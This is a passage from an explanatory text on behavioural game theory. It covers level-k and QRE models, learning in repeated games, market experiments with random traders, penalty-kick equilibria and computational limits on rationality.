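The combined rule uses features of each game to predict whether level 1 with risk aversion or the best equilibrium is more likely to be right. It mostly switches to equilibrium when an equilibrium that doesn't include the level-1 action gives both players high payoffs. Equilibrium therefore predicts play well in some new games, but this doesn't show that people reason their way to it. In the example, someone who simply looks for the highest payoff would also choose A.

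Level 1 did better in the random games than in the laboratory games, and the difference in players doesn't explain why. When people on Mechanical Turk played the laboratory games, level 1 correctly predicted the most common choice in 68 per cent of them, close to the original 72 per cent. The random games were simpler, with more dominated actions and fewer equilibria. A researcher who tested only the random games would have concluded that level 1 with risk aversion was almost a complete theory of the most common choice.

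### Noise that varies from game to game

For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each of the 4,673 participants played 20 games online for a bonus of up to 50 cents, facing a new opponent each time and seeing no results until the end.

The benchmark for completeness was a neural network, a flexible formula with very many adjustable values, which predicted the share of people choosing each action directly from the eight payoffs. Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent. Its squared error was higher than if it had predicted an even split in every game. For example, if people split 70 to 30 and the equilibrium predicts that everyone will choose the more popular action, its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, compared with 0.2² = 0.04 for an even split.

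Most of this failure comes from ignoring players' mistakes. The table shows the completeness of level-2 and QRE models as Zhu and colleagues added features.

| What the model allows for | Level 2 | QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Noisy choices and risk aversion | 79% | 78% |
| The same, plus wrong beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% | 86% |
| The same, with both kinds of noise varying between games | 96% | 95% |

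In the last step, a neural network set the precision separately for each game, whereas earlier models had used one value for all games. Only adding noise had improved predictions more. The results suggest that people are much better at finding their best response in some games than in others, even when the difference in expected payoff is the same. Letting the mix of reasoning levels also vary by game raised completeness only to 97 per cent. Varying the noise in players' own choices mattered more than varying their beliefs about the opponent's noise.

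### Measuring a game's complexity

The researchers then built an index of complexity from features of the games that were linked to how noisy choices were. Choices were less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. They were noisier when payoffs varied more, when finding a stable choice took more steps of reasoning, and when the player's two actions were hard to compare.

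To measure the last feature, they take the average gap between the two actions' payoffs and subtract the difference between the actions' average payoffs. Suppose A pays 17 or 30, depending on the opponent's action, and B pays 34 or 15. The gaps are 17 and 15, which average 16, but the average payoffs differ by only 1, so the score is 15. If B paid 34 or 45 instead, it would be better in both cases and the score would be 0.

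The researchers tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new players. In games that scored higher on the index, people took longer to choose and were less sure that they had chosen well. Both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation between games in either decision time or confidence. It explained only a third of the variation in the estimated noise.

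Some of that noise may come from players' dislike of unequal payoffs rather than from the difficulty of the game. The feature with the largest weight was how far the player's highest possible payoff exceeded the opponent's. A player who gives up money to avoid an unequal result may find the game easy, but her choice will count as a mistake in a model based only on her own payoff.

### Similar scores from different models

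Level 2 and QRE tied at 76.5 per cent although they make conflicting assumptions about what players expect of their opponents, so we can't tell from the scores which is closer to the truth. This wouldn't matter to Friedman, who judged models by their predictions, but finding out how people reason requires other evidence, such as what information players look up or how they explain their choices to a teammate.

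A high score is also less impressive if the model could have fitted almost anything, which was Haile and colleagues' complaint about QRE. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) therefore recommends reporting a model's restrictiveness (how much conceivable behaviour it rules out) alongside its completeness.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a measure that takes account of how likely each setting is under a theory, and penalises a theory that gives more weight to settings that predict badly. The usual measure scores a model only at its best-fitting settings, so it gives the same score to a theory that predicts about 1.5 steps of reasoning and one that predicts about 0.7, if both allow the same range.

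*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested how well AI language models predict people's choices in the 2,416 games. In all 12 types of game, models with extra training to make them behave as their developers want predicted better than the versions without it. One suggested reason is that this training reinforces textbook answers, which people may follow more closely in one-shot games than in repeated ones, where reputation and retaliation matter. But the low score for Nash equilibrium shows that people can still be far from the textbook answer in one-shot games.

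### Different players behind one average

Zhu and colleagues tried to predict the share of people choosing each action, not what each person would do. If 60 per cent choose A, each person may have a 60 per cent chance of choosing A, or 60 per cent of people may be certain to choose it. The average is the same in both cases, but a player who had seen her opponent's past choices could predict his next one much better in the second.

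In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), a language model described each person's type from their choices in other games, then used the description to predict their choice in a new one. With the best number of dimensions for each of ten games, the average error was 11 per cent higher than that of a method trained on other people's choices in the same game. Using a randomly selected person's choice as the prediction gave an error 43 per cent higher than the trained method's, so people's choices in other games contain useful information about them. However, the language model may have seen these games in its training data, which would make the task easier than predicting play in a truly new game.

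### Choosing which games to test

Zhu and colleagues' games are far more varied than earlier collections, but they all have at least one pure-strategy equilibrium. This excludes all versions of matching pennies, including the asymmetric ones for which QRE and Nash equilibrium make clearly different predictions. Each player also has only two actions, so different rules often lead to the same choice.

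Fudenberg and Liang think it is hard to say which mix of games matters most for economics, partly because small tables of payoffs are a simplification. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out what their options are and what the other person wants before they can reason about the game.

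## When simple players reach equilibrium, and when they do not

Defenders of equilibrium can accept that it predicts badly how people first play a game and still hold that it describes how they play after enough practice. Nash offered an early version of this defence in his mass-action account, but he simply assumed that play settles. Economists have since tried to examine that assumption by working out where different learning rules lead and by having people play the same game many times.

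### Three ways to learn from past rounds

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes that the other chooses with fixed probabilities and estimates them from the past:

expected chance of action a = rounds in which the other player chose a / rounds so far

If Bob has played Left in seven of ten rounds, Ann expects Left with probability 0.7 and plays her best response. If each player eventually settles on one action, their beliefs become correct, so those actions form a Nash equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games, the share of rounds in which players use each action approaches equilibrium even if they never stop switching.

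Reinforcement learning requires much less of a player. In a version that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published in 1995, she keeps a weight for each action, adds her payoff to the weight of the action she just took, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. If two actions each have a weight of 10 and she takes the first and earns 5, its probability rises from 50 per cent to 15/25, or 60 per cent. She doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance, or even that there is another player.

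Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two. In their model each action has an attraction A, which the player updates after every round t:

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

A(t) = [φN(t − 1)A(t − 1) + wπ(t)] / N(t)

Here π(t) is what the action earned in that round, or would have earned if she had used it. The weight w is 1 for the action she used and δ for the others. N measures her experience, φ controls how slowly old payoffs fade, and ρ controls how slowly old experience fades. A logit formula like the one in QRE then turns attractions into choice probabilities.

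Suppose Ann chose an action that earned 2 and could have earned 6 with another. If δ is 0, she counts 2 for the first action and nothing for the second, as in reinforcement learning. If δ is 1, she counts 2 for the first and 6 for the second. If ρ also equals φ, each action's attraction is the payoff she would expect from it given the opponent's past choices, so she learns as in fictitious play, except that she may make mistakes and give recent rounds more weight.

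Camerer and Ho used part of the data from three sets of experiments to predict the rest. They found that δ was usually about 0.5, so people gave missed payoffs about half the weight of real ones. The combined model generally beat both special cases, although belief learning did better in some games of pure conflict. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong tested a later version, which has only one adjustable number, on seven games. It predicted play in new games as accurately as the original did, and reliably better than an equilibrium model that allows for mistakes.

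### Learning that never settles

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can go round in circles. One version of his example uses these payoffs:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose play starts at (Top, Left), where Row gets 1 and Column gets nothing. Once Column has seen Top often enough, he switches to Right. Row now gets nothing, and once she has seen Right often enough, she switches to Bottom. Column then moves to Centre, Row to Middle, Column to Left and Row back to Top.

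Each switch takes longer than the one before, because a player has to see enough of the new action to outweigh a longer history. In the long run, each stretch without a switch lasts about 47 per cent longer than the last, and each full cycle takes about ten times as long as the last. The share of rounds in which players use each action therefore never settles. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and earn a third of a point per round. Both do better than that while they keep cycling, because one of them gets a point every round and each player's long-run average stays above 0.4.

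People would probably not behave like this for long. Someone who had seen Right 50 times in a row would surely stop treating it as one of several random choices. But other learning processes have the same problem as fictitious play. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth learning process in which players ignore each other's payoffs leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Researchers therefore have to check whether experience leads to equilibrium in each kind of game.

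### Guesses that fall towards 0

The guessing game supports the defence. Nagel's groups played four rounds, and after each one she wrote all the guesses and the target on the blackboard. The first row of the table shows the average results for the four groups whose target was two-thirds of the average. The other rows show what would have happened, starting from the same first round, if everyone had followed a simple rule.

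| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 36.7 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Two-thirds of the average over all earlier rounds (fictitious play) | | 24.5 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Two-thirds of the last round's average | | 24.5 | 16.3 | 10.9 |
| Two-thirds of two-thirds of the last round's average | | 16.3 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

The averages fell almost as if everyone had guessed one step below the previous average. The most common guess in each later round was about two steps below it, but other players barely changed their guesses or raised them, which kept the average up.

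Nagel concluded that as people gained experience, they kept taking about the same number of steps of reasoning, but from a starting point that kept falling. The evidence for this is good but not perfect, because the share of people in these groups who took three or more steps rose from 19 per cent in the second and third rounds to 33 per cent in the fourth.

Nagel preferred a simpler explanation, that players adjust toward what would have won the last round. Suppose the average was 40 and a player guessed 30 in the next round, or 0.75 times that average. If the target was then 20, the right multiple would have been 0.5, so the rule predicts that she will use a lower multiple next time. Among players who had not just won, 73 per cent of changes were in the predicted direction.

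Even after four rounds, 0 was not a winning guess. In one group whose target was half the average, the median guess in the last round was 0.57, but a few high guesses raised the average to 13. When the target was four-thirds of the average, the best response was 100 from the second round on. Only 16 per cent of people chose 100 in the second round, but 68 per cent did in the fourth.

### Claims that stay high

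In the traveler's dilemma, experience doesn't always lead players to the equilibrium. Monica Capra, Goeree, Holt and Rosario Gomez published a repeated version in 1999, which Holt describes in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. Groups of about 10 to 12 people played ten rounds with randomly changing partners, claiming between 80 and 200 cents each round. The equilibrium claim was 80 cents, whatever the penalty.

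With a penalty of 80 cents, claims averaged about 120 in the first round and settled near 81. With a penalty of 5 cents, they started at about 180 and rose to around 195. As they learned, players facing the large penalty moved to the equilibrium, while those facing the small one ended up almost as far from it as the rules allowed.

To see why, suppose that other people's claims are spread evenly between 160 and 200 cents. A player who raises her claim by one cent gains a cent if her partner has claimed more. But the extra cent has about a 1 in 40 chance of taking her from just below her partner's claim to just above it. If the reward and penalty are 5 cents each, she then loses the reward and pays the penalty, so the risk costs her an average of 10/40, or a quarter of a cent. Raising her claim is worthwhile until only a quarter of the others are above her, at about 190. With a reward and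 penalty of 80, the same risk costs 160/40, or 4 cents, so she should go down to 160 or below. As others do the same, claims keep falling.

High claims would also unravel under the small penalty if everyone claimed exactly the same amount. But in Holt's classroom game with a 10-cent penalty, claims still ranged from 110 to 200 after ten rounds, so nobody could tell exactly how low to claim. The average was 146, slightly higher than in the first round. When Holt raised the penalty to 50 cents for the same students, claims fell to 80 within several rounds.

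Two of those students began at the equilibrium claim of 80 but raised their claims after facing one of 195. A Nobel Prize-winning economist played an online version against recorded opponents who claimed about 180 on average. He kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25 per cent less than a law student who had faced the same opponents.

People in both conditions seem to have learned which choices paid. QRE fits their eventual behavior much better than Nash equilibrium does, so the claim that experience leads to equilibrium is easier to defend if the equilibrium allows for mistakes.

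### How much a naive minority matters

Some people may never learn, and the effect on everyone else depends on the game. Suppose 20 per cent of players in a guessing game always guess 50, while the other 80 per cent know this and guess the target exactly. If the target is two-thirds of the average m, then

m = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × ⅔m

which gives an average of about 21 instead of 0. The rational players guess about 14. They are right to do so, but if they had all guessed 0, the average would have been only 10. Their best responses more than double the effect of the naive players' mistake.

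Now let the target be 100 minus two-thirds of the average, so that the equilibrium is 60. The equation becomes

m = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (100 − ⅔m)

and the average is about 58.7. Here the rational players guess slightly more than 60, which partly makes up for the low guesses.

The naive players are 50 away from equilibrium in the first game and 10 away in the second, so their effects should be compared relative to that error. Although they make up 20 per cent of the players in both games, they move the average by 43 per cent of their error in the first and 13 per cent in the second.

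Economists call actions strategic complements if each person wants to do more when others do more, as in the first game, and strategic substitutes if each wants to do less, as in the second. Outputs in Cournot's market are substitutes, because a firm should produce less if its rival produces more. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman studied mixtures of naive and sophisticated people and found that naive people have a disproportionately large effect under complements, and sophisticated people under substitutes.

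In a 1989 article, Haltiwanger and Waldman showed that an economy in which forecasts are right on average typically has a different equilibrium from one in which each person forecasts correctly. The difference is larger when people gain more from acting alike. This result weakens a common defence of Muth's rational expectations, that forecasts need to be right only on average because individual errors cancel out.

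In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008), Fehr and Tyran tested how complements and substitutes affect the way people adjust their prices to a new equilibrium. Prices adjusted extremely quickly under substitutes and very slowly under complements. People looked ahead under substitutes, but under complements they mostly expected what they had seen before. The game itself therefore affected how rational their expectations were, unlike in the calculation above, where the mixture of naive and rational players is fixed. Fehr and Tyran's earlier article, *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005), had argued that a rational minority may be enough to produce a rational outcome under substitutes, while a little irrationality can have large effects under complements.

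Fictitious play suggests another reason for the difference in speed. If everyone starts at 50 and responds to the average of all earlier rounds, guesses in the two-thirds game go from 50 to 33, 28 and 25. In the other game they go from 50 to 67, 61 and 60.5. The other game converges faster because past guesses that are too high offset those that are too low, whereas every past guess in the two-thirds game is too high. *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games* (Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel, 2019) cites experiments by Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger in which guesses also converged faster when the target fell as the average rose.

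The naive minority could disappear as players gain experience, but only if no new players arrive. Benhabib and colleagues report that when Robert Slonim kept adding newcomers to groups playing the guessing game, guesses stayed away from equilibrium.

### Markets with random traders

Markets can do well with traders who learn nothing. In a continuous double auction, buyers can bid and sellers can make offers at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid and an offer meet. Vernon Smith found in 1962 that people trading under these rules quickly reached the competitive equilibrium, even though each person knew only their own values or costs. At the equilibrium price, buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell.

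In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs. According to Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012), each market had 12 traders, who picked prices at random between 1 and 200. One type of trader could pick any price, while the other could not trade at a loss, so a buyer never bid more than the item was worth to her and a seller never asked for less than his cost.

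Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. If a buyer values an item at 100 and it costs the seller 60, a sale creates a gain of 40 at any price. Markets of random traders who could not make losses were close to 99 per cent efficient, about the same as markets of business students. Random traders without that restriction did worse. Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of the auction, rather than the traders' intelligence or desire for profit, produce most of the efficiency.

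Efficiency is an easy test to pass, though, because it doesn't depend on the price. Suppose six sellers each have one item that costs them 50, and three buyers each want one and value it at 100. The equilibrium price is 50, because at any higher price a seller without a buyer would offer to sell for less. Random traders might agree on any price from 50 to 100. As long as all three buyers trade, efficiency is 100 per cent, even if none of them pays the equilibrium price.

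In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical, and that simple probability theory predicts how far. When they gave the programs a basic way to learn, the results came much closer to those of human traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, add that random traders' prices don't settle down even in the kind of market Gode and Sunder used. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that estimated from past bids and offers whether a price would be accepted, and then chose the most profitable one.

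Gjerstad and Shachat also object to treating the ban on losses as one of the market's rules. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint, but a real buyer often has more money than an item is worth to her, and market organisers don't know how much she values it. Buyers therefore have to refuse loss-making deals themselves. Doing so takes only minimal rationality, but the random traders were much less efficient without it.

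The experiment still shows that a market can capture nearly all the gains from trade with very little rationality.

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, now argues more cautiously that some important market outcomes hardly depend on traders' intelligence, while others do. For example, Ladley reports that efficiency drops when random traders take part in several linked markets.

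### Penalty kicks and professionals

Mixed equilibria are harder to reach through experience, because players have to use each action in the right proportion and without a pattern. Students often fail to do this. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) found substantial departures from equilibrium when people repeatedly played games of pure conflict with four or six actions per player. A form of reinforcement learning, in which people favoured actions that had paid more on average, best explained their choices.

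Professional footballers have much more practice. A penalty kick takes about a third of a second to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 penalties in a 2003 article. The table shows how often kickers scored. A player's natural side is the one to which he kicks more easily.

| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper goes to the other side |
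|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the natural side** | 70% | 93% |
| **Kick to the other side** | 95% | 58% |

In the equilibrium calculated from the unrounded figures, kickers choose their natural side 61.5 per cent of the time and goalkeepers go to that side 58.0 per cent of the time. In practice, kickers chose it 60.0 per cent of the time and goalkeepers 57.7 per cent.

Averages this close could hide individual players who favour one side too much. Palacios-Huerta checked whether each of the most frequent kickers and goalkeepers was equally successful on both sides, and whether their choices followed a pattern. Nearly all passed both tests. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had also found results consistent with equilibrium in 459 French and Italian penalties. But tests of individual players can miss quite large mistakes. If a kicker scores with 14 of 15 shots to one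 side and 11 of 15 to the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij then asked whether footballers would play as well in a laboratory. In 2008 they reported that Spanish professionals stayed close to equilibrium in two card games, one with payoffs based on penalty kicks, while students did not. This would mean people can transfer a skill learned in one game to another that looks quite different.

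Two articles in 2010 disputed this. Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested American professional footballers and professional poker and bridge players on similar games, and no group played close to equilibrium. John Wooders reanalysed the Spanish data and found that professionals who had used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. Their totals were close to the equilibrium proportions, but someone choosing at random has no reason to correct earlier imbalances. By this test, the students were closer to equilibrium than the professionals.

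The dispute is about whether the skill transfers, and does not affect the results from real penalties. Those players had practised one game for years, against opponents who could study their past kicks and had a strong incentive to exploit any habit.

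## Treating limited reasoning as optimal use of limited means

Few people practise any decision as much as professional footballers practise penalties, and someone who settles for less than the best choice may have better uses for her time. Many economists therefore still assume that people optimise, but that they take into account the time and effort of searching and thinking. Kenneth Arrow, one of the founders of modern equilibrium theory, took this view furthest. In 2004 he called boundedly rational procedures "fully optimal procedures when one takes account of the cost of computation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

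### Searching until it stops paying

Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, applied this idea to shopping. In February 1959, dealers in Chicago quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. A buyer who visits more dealers can expect to find a lower price, but each visit takes time. She should keep searching until another visit would cost as much as she expects it to save.

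In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3.

| Sellers visited | Expected lowest price | Saved by the last visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | – |
| 2 | $2.25 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $2.125 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $2.0625 | 6.25 cents |

If each visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should visit three sellers. If she wants ten units, each visit saves ten times as much, so she should visit six.

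The best way to search is easy to miss, even in a problem this small. This plan is not the best one, because it fixes the number of visits in advance. A buyer who wants one unit and visits three sellers spends about $2.43 on average, including the cost of the visits. If she stops at the first seller who asks $2, she makes two visits and spends $2.20 on average.

### Who decides how much to think?

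Stigler's buyer also has to know how much prices vary. Stigler admitted that someone entering a wholly new market would have no idea of this, and so no idea how much to search.

Simon thought the difficulty was general. He had shown in 1956 that a house sale can be described in Stigler's way, but he objected that the seller would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching when her situation was already too complicated for full rationality. Similarly, a firm that struggles to estimate the demand for its products would also have to estimate what it would gain from knowing that demand more precisely. Arrow (1986), in *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System*, made a related point about the standard theory. Most goods for future delivery have no market today, so people have to predict their prices, which is far harder than optimising at known prices.

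Accounting for the time and effort of thinking also seems to start an endless regress. Suppose a chess player has five minutes left on her clock. Before choosing a move, she has to decide how long to think about it. That depends on how much each extra minute would improve her move, which is hard to know without thinking. She could spend time working that out, but then she would have to decide how much time, and so on. Each problem in the series is at least as hard as the one before, so a person who can't solve the original problem has little hope of solving the others.

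A theorist can stop the regress at the second step, by calculating how much thinking would be best and ignoring the effort that calculation takes. This is reasonable if small mistakes about how much to think make little difference to the result, as in the five-day house sale, where a roughly right aspiration level did almost as well as the best one.

The usual reply is that nobody has to choose the procedure, because learning or evolution has already selected it. Simon allowed that aspiration levels that adjust with experience might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search. But this reply has the same limits as Friedman's "as if" defence. To learn how much to think, people need many similar problems and results that show whether more thought would have helped. Someone who sells only one house in her life has neither. Evolution has had much longer to select procedures, but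 only for problems like those people's ancestors faced.

The following models all calculate the best procedure without charging the person for finding it, so they rely on one of these replies.

### Machines too small to count

One way to limit players is to restrict the strategies they can carry out. The game theorist Abraham Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, points out that even writing down the number of strategies in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. He considers only strategies that a finite automaton, the simplest model of a computer, can carry out. An automaton has a fixed number of states, and it works like this:

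1. It begins in a particular state.
2. Each state prescribes an action.
3. The current state and the other player's action determine the next state.

The grim trigger strategy needs only two states. It cooperates in the friendly state and stays there as long as the other player cooperates. If the other player defects, it moves to the hostile state and defects for the rest of the game.

Suppose two players use grim trigger for 200 rounds with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournament, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1 and a lone defector gets 5. If a player defects before the last round, she gains 2 points and then loses at least 2 in the rounds that follow. She can come out ahead only by first defecting in round 200. Without any limit on strategies, she would do so, and backward induction would then lead both players to defect from the start.

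An automaton needs 200 states to defect only in round 200. Its partner cooperates in every round, so the partner's moves don't show how many rounds have passed. If the automaton returned to an earlier state before it had defected, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. It therefore needs 199 different states for cooperating and one for defecting. If both players are limited to fewer than 200 states, neither can gain by switching from grim trigger, and cooperating in every round is an equilibrium.

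In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman proved the more surprising result that cooperation is possible even if the limits are so large that the automata have more than enough states to count the rounds. His later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* showed that it is enough for the limit on one player's automaton to grow more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. Halpern and Pass explain in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) that this works because the players take random actions for a while and have to remember them, which uses up the states they would need for counting.

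Halpern and Pass object that these strategies are too complex to explain why ordinary people cooperate. The theory also rules out few outcomes. In a long enough game, it allows almost any feasible average payoffs, from those of mutual defection to those of full cooperation, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure alone.

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation*, name bounded recall as the other common way to limit complexity in repeated games. A player who remembers only the last few rounds has a similar problem with grim trigger, because after a long run of cooperation she cannot tell round 150 from round 200.

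Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 model instead lets players use an automaton of any size, but they prefer a smaller one if it earns as much. This undermines grim trigger in an infinitely repeated game. If both players use it, neither ever enters the state that punishes defection, so each can save a state by switching to an automaton that always cooperates. But the other player can then defect without being punished. In Rubinstein's equilibria, each automaton contains only states that it uses during play, so players can't keep a punishment in reserve without ever using it.

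### Paying for attention

An automaton follows its strategy perfectly, so its limits don't produce the random mistakes in QRE. Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, is one explanation for such mistakes. A person could find out everything relevant to her choice, but attention takes effort, so she decides how much to find out.

Suppose one of two phone plans would save a customer $10 and the other nothing, and she has no idea which is which. She studies them until she is right with probability p. The theory measures her remaining uncertainty by its entropy,

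−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is ln 2, or about 0.69, when she is only guessing, and 0 when she is certain. If each unit by which she reduces the entropy costs κ dollars, her expected gain after subtracting the cost of attention is

10p − κ[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

At the best value of p, a slightly more accurate choice would cost exactly as much as it gained, so

10 = κ ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−10/κ))

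This is the logit formula from QRE, with a precision of 1/κ. If κ is $5, she studies the plans until she has an 88 per cent chance of choosing the right one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would add about 69 cents to her expected saving but require about 83 cents' worth of attention.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proved the general result in 2015. A person's choices follow the ordinary logit formula if she has no reason to favour any option before she looks. Otherwise, the formula gives more weight to the options she chooses more often on average. This helps with a known flaw in the ordinary formula. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The ordinary formula raises her chance of taking a bus to two-thirds. In Matějka and McKay's model, she knows that the two buses are the same,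 so the chance stays at one half.

The derivation gives the errors in the logit formula a meaning, but it assumes that the cost of attention is proportional to the reduction in entropy. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh tested this assumption in the laboratory. People paid more attention when more money was at stake, as rational inattention predicts, but the pattern did not fit the assumed cost. Some facts were also harder to tell apart than others, which the entropy formula does not account for.

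This approach also assumes that the customer can work out, without effort, how to divide her attention, even though that problem is usually harder than choosing between two phone plans.

### Deriving a heuristic

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to people's mental steps. They call a way of thinking resource-rational if, of all those a person's brain could carry out, it has the highest expected benefit after a deduction for the time and effort it takes.

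One of their examples is anchoring, in which a starting number pulls people's estimates towards it. Kahneman and Tversky spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

In Lieder and Griffiths' account, a person starts from the anchor and considers a slightly different number. If the new number is a better fit with what she knows, she usually moves to it, and then she repeats the step. Early adjustments help more than later ones. Suppose the anchor is 40 too low and each adjustment closes half the remaining gap, on average. The adjustments then reduce the error by 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. If an adjustment is worth the effort only when it reduces the error by at least 3, she should stop after three, with an estimate that is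 still 5 too low. If she is in a hurry and that threshold doubles to 6, she should stop after two, with an estimate that is 10 too low.

On this account, a person who stops with a biased estimate isn't making a mistake, because removing the rest of the bias would take more time than the added accuracy is worth. It also predicts that people will adjust further from an anchor when errors matter more, and less when time matters more. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues found both effects in experiments that varied the importance of errors and time separately, whether participants were given the anchor or came up with it themselves.

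These experiments support the claim that people respond sensibly to costs, but they don't show that people stop at the best point. A theorist who can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour can make almost any heuristic look optimal.

Resource rationality may also help explain how people choose between heuristics, a question that Todd and Gigerenzer left open. Lieder and Griffiths proposed in 2017 that people learn to use a problem's features to predict how well each heuristic will do and how long it will take. People can then rely on a prediction from experience instead of endlessly deciding how to decide, although this only works for problems that resemble earlier ones.

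### When randomising costs something

Halpern and Pass brought the cost of computing directly into game theory. In one of their examples, a player sees a large number and can either say whether it is prime or take $1 without answering. A right answer earns her $2 and a wrong one loses her $1,000. According to standard theory, she should work out the answer however long the number is. But if the number is long enough, working it out would cost more than the extra dollar, and most people would take the $1.

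In their general model, each player chooses a program to play for her. Her result depends on the actions of all the programs and on the complexity of the computation, which can vary with the input. An equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by switching to a different program.

Some games no longer have an equilibrium once payoffs include a deduction for computation. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that the deduction is 1 for a program that always makes the same choice and 2 for a program that randomises. Whatever the other player does, some fixed choice does at least as well as randomising before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed choices, at least one could do better by switching to the choice that beats the other's.

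The problem remains even if the first 10,000 steps of computing are free. A player who has only a fair coin can toss it twice and choose rock for two heads, paper for heads then tails, and scissors for tails then heads. After two tails she has to start again, which can happen any number of times. With a limited number of tosses, every probability is a whole number divided by a power of two, so none can be exactly one third. But she can get very close, and the game still has an approximate equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass also prove that if randomising is free, an exact equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions.

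They use the same model to explain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. Tit-for-tat needs no memory if a player can see the other's last move when she chooses. To defect only in the last round, she also has to keep track of the round number. That defection gains her 2 points in their version, but later rounds count for less. If each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, those 2 points are worth only 0.01 after 50 rounds. Even a tiny cost of memory is then enough to make tit-for-tat an equilibrium.

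This explanation is simpler than Neyman's and testable. Halpern and Pass suggest showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If cooperation then breaks down sooner, the effort of keeping count probably helped sustain it.

They also consider tennis players, who switch too often between serving left and right, just as the Spanish footballers switched too often in the card games. A server who randomises perfectly may lose concentration, and so may a receiver who tries to detect a pattern. An imperfect mix of serves can therefore be an equilibrium if looking for its flaws would hurt the receiver's play more than finding them would help it.

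Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a theorist can turn any strategies that a computer can carry out into an equilibrium by attaching a large enough computational penalty to the alternatives. The model therefore explains behaviour only if there is independent reason to believe the penalties exist, such as evidence that people find it hard to randomise. It also assumes that players already know which program is best, which Halpern and Pass think is appropriate for players with enough experience of the game.

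### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no quick way to find one. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Other proofs soon covered three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for two.

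PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into a search through an enormous number of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. The search starts from a known point with an arrow out but none in, which is the start of a line. The line has to end somewhere, so there must be at least one other endpoint. But if you can only follow the arrows one at a time, you may need an astronomical number of steps to reach it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for PPAD, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

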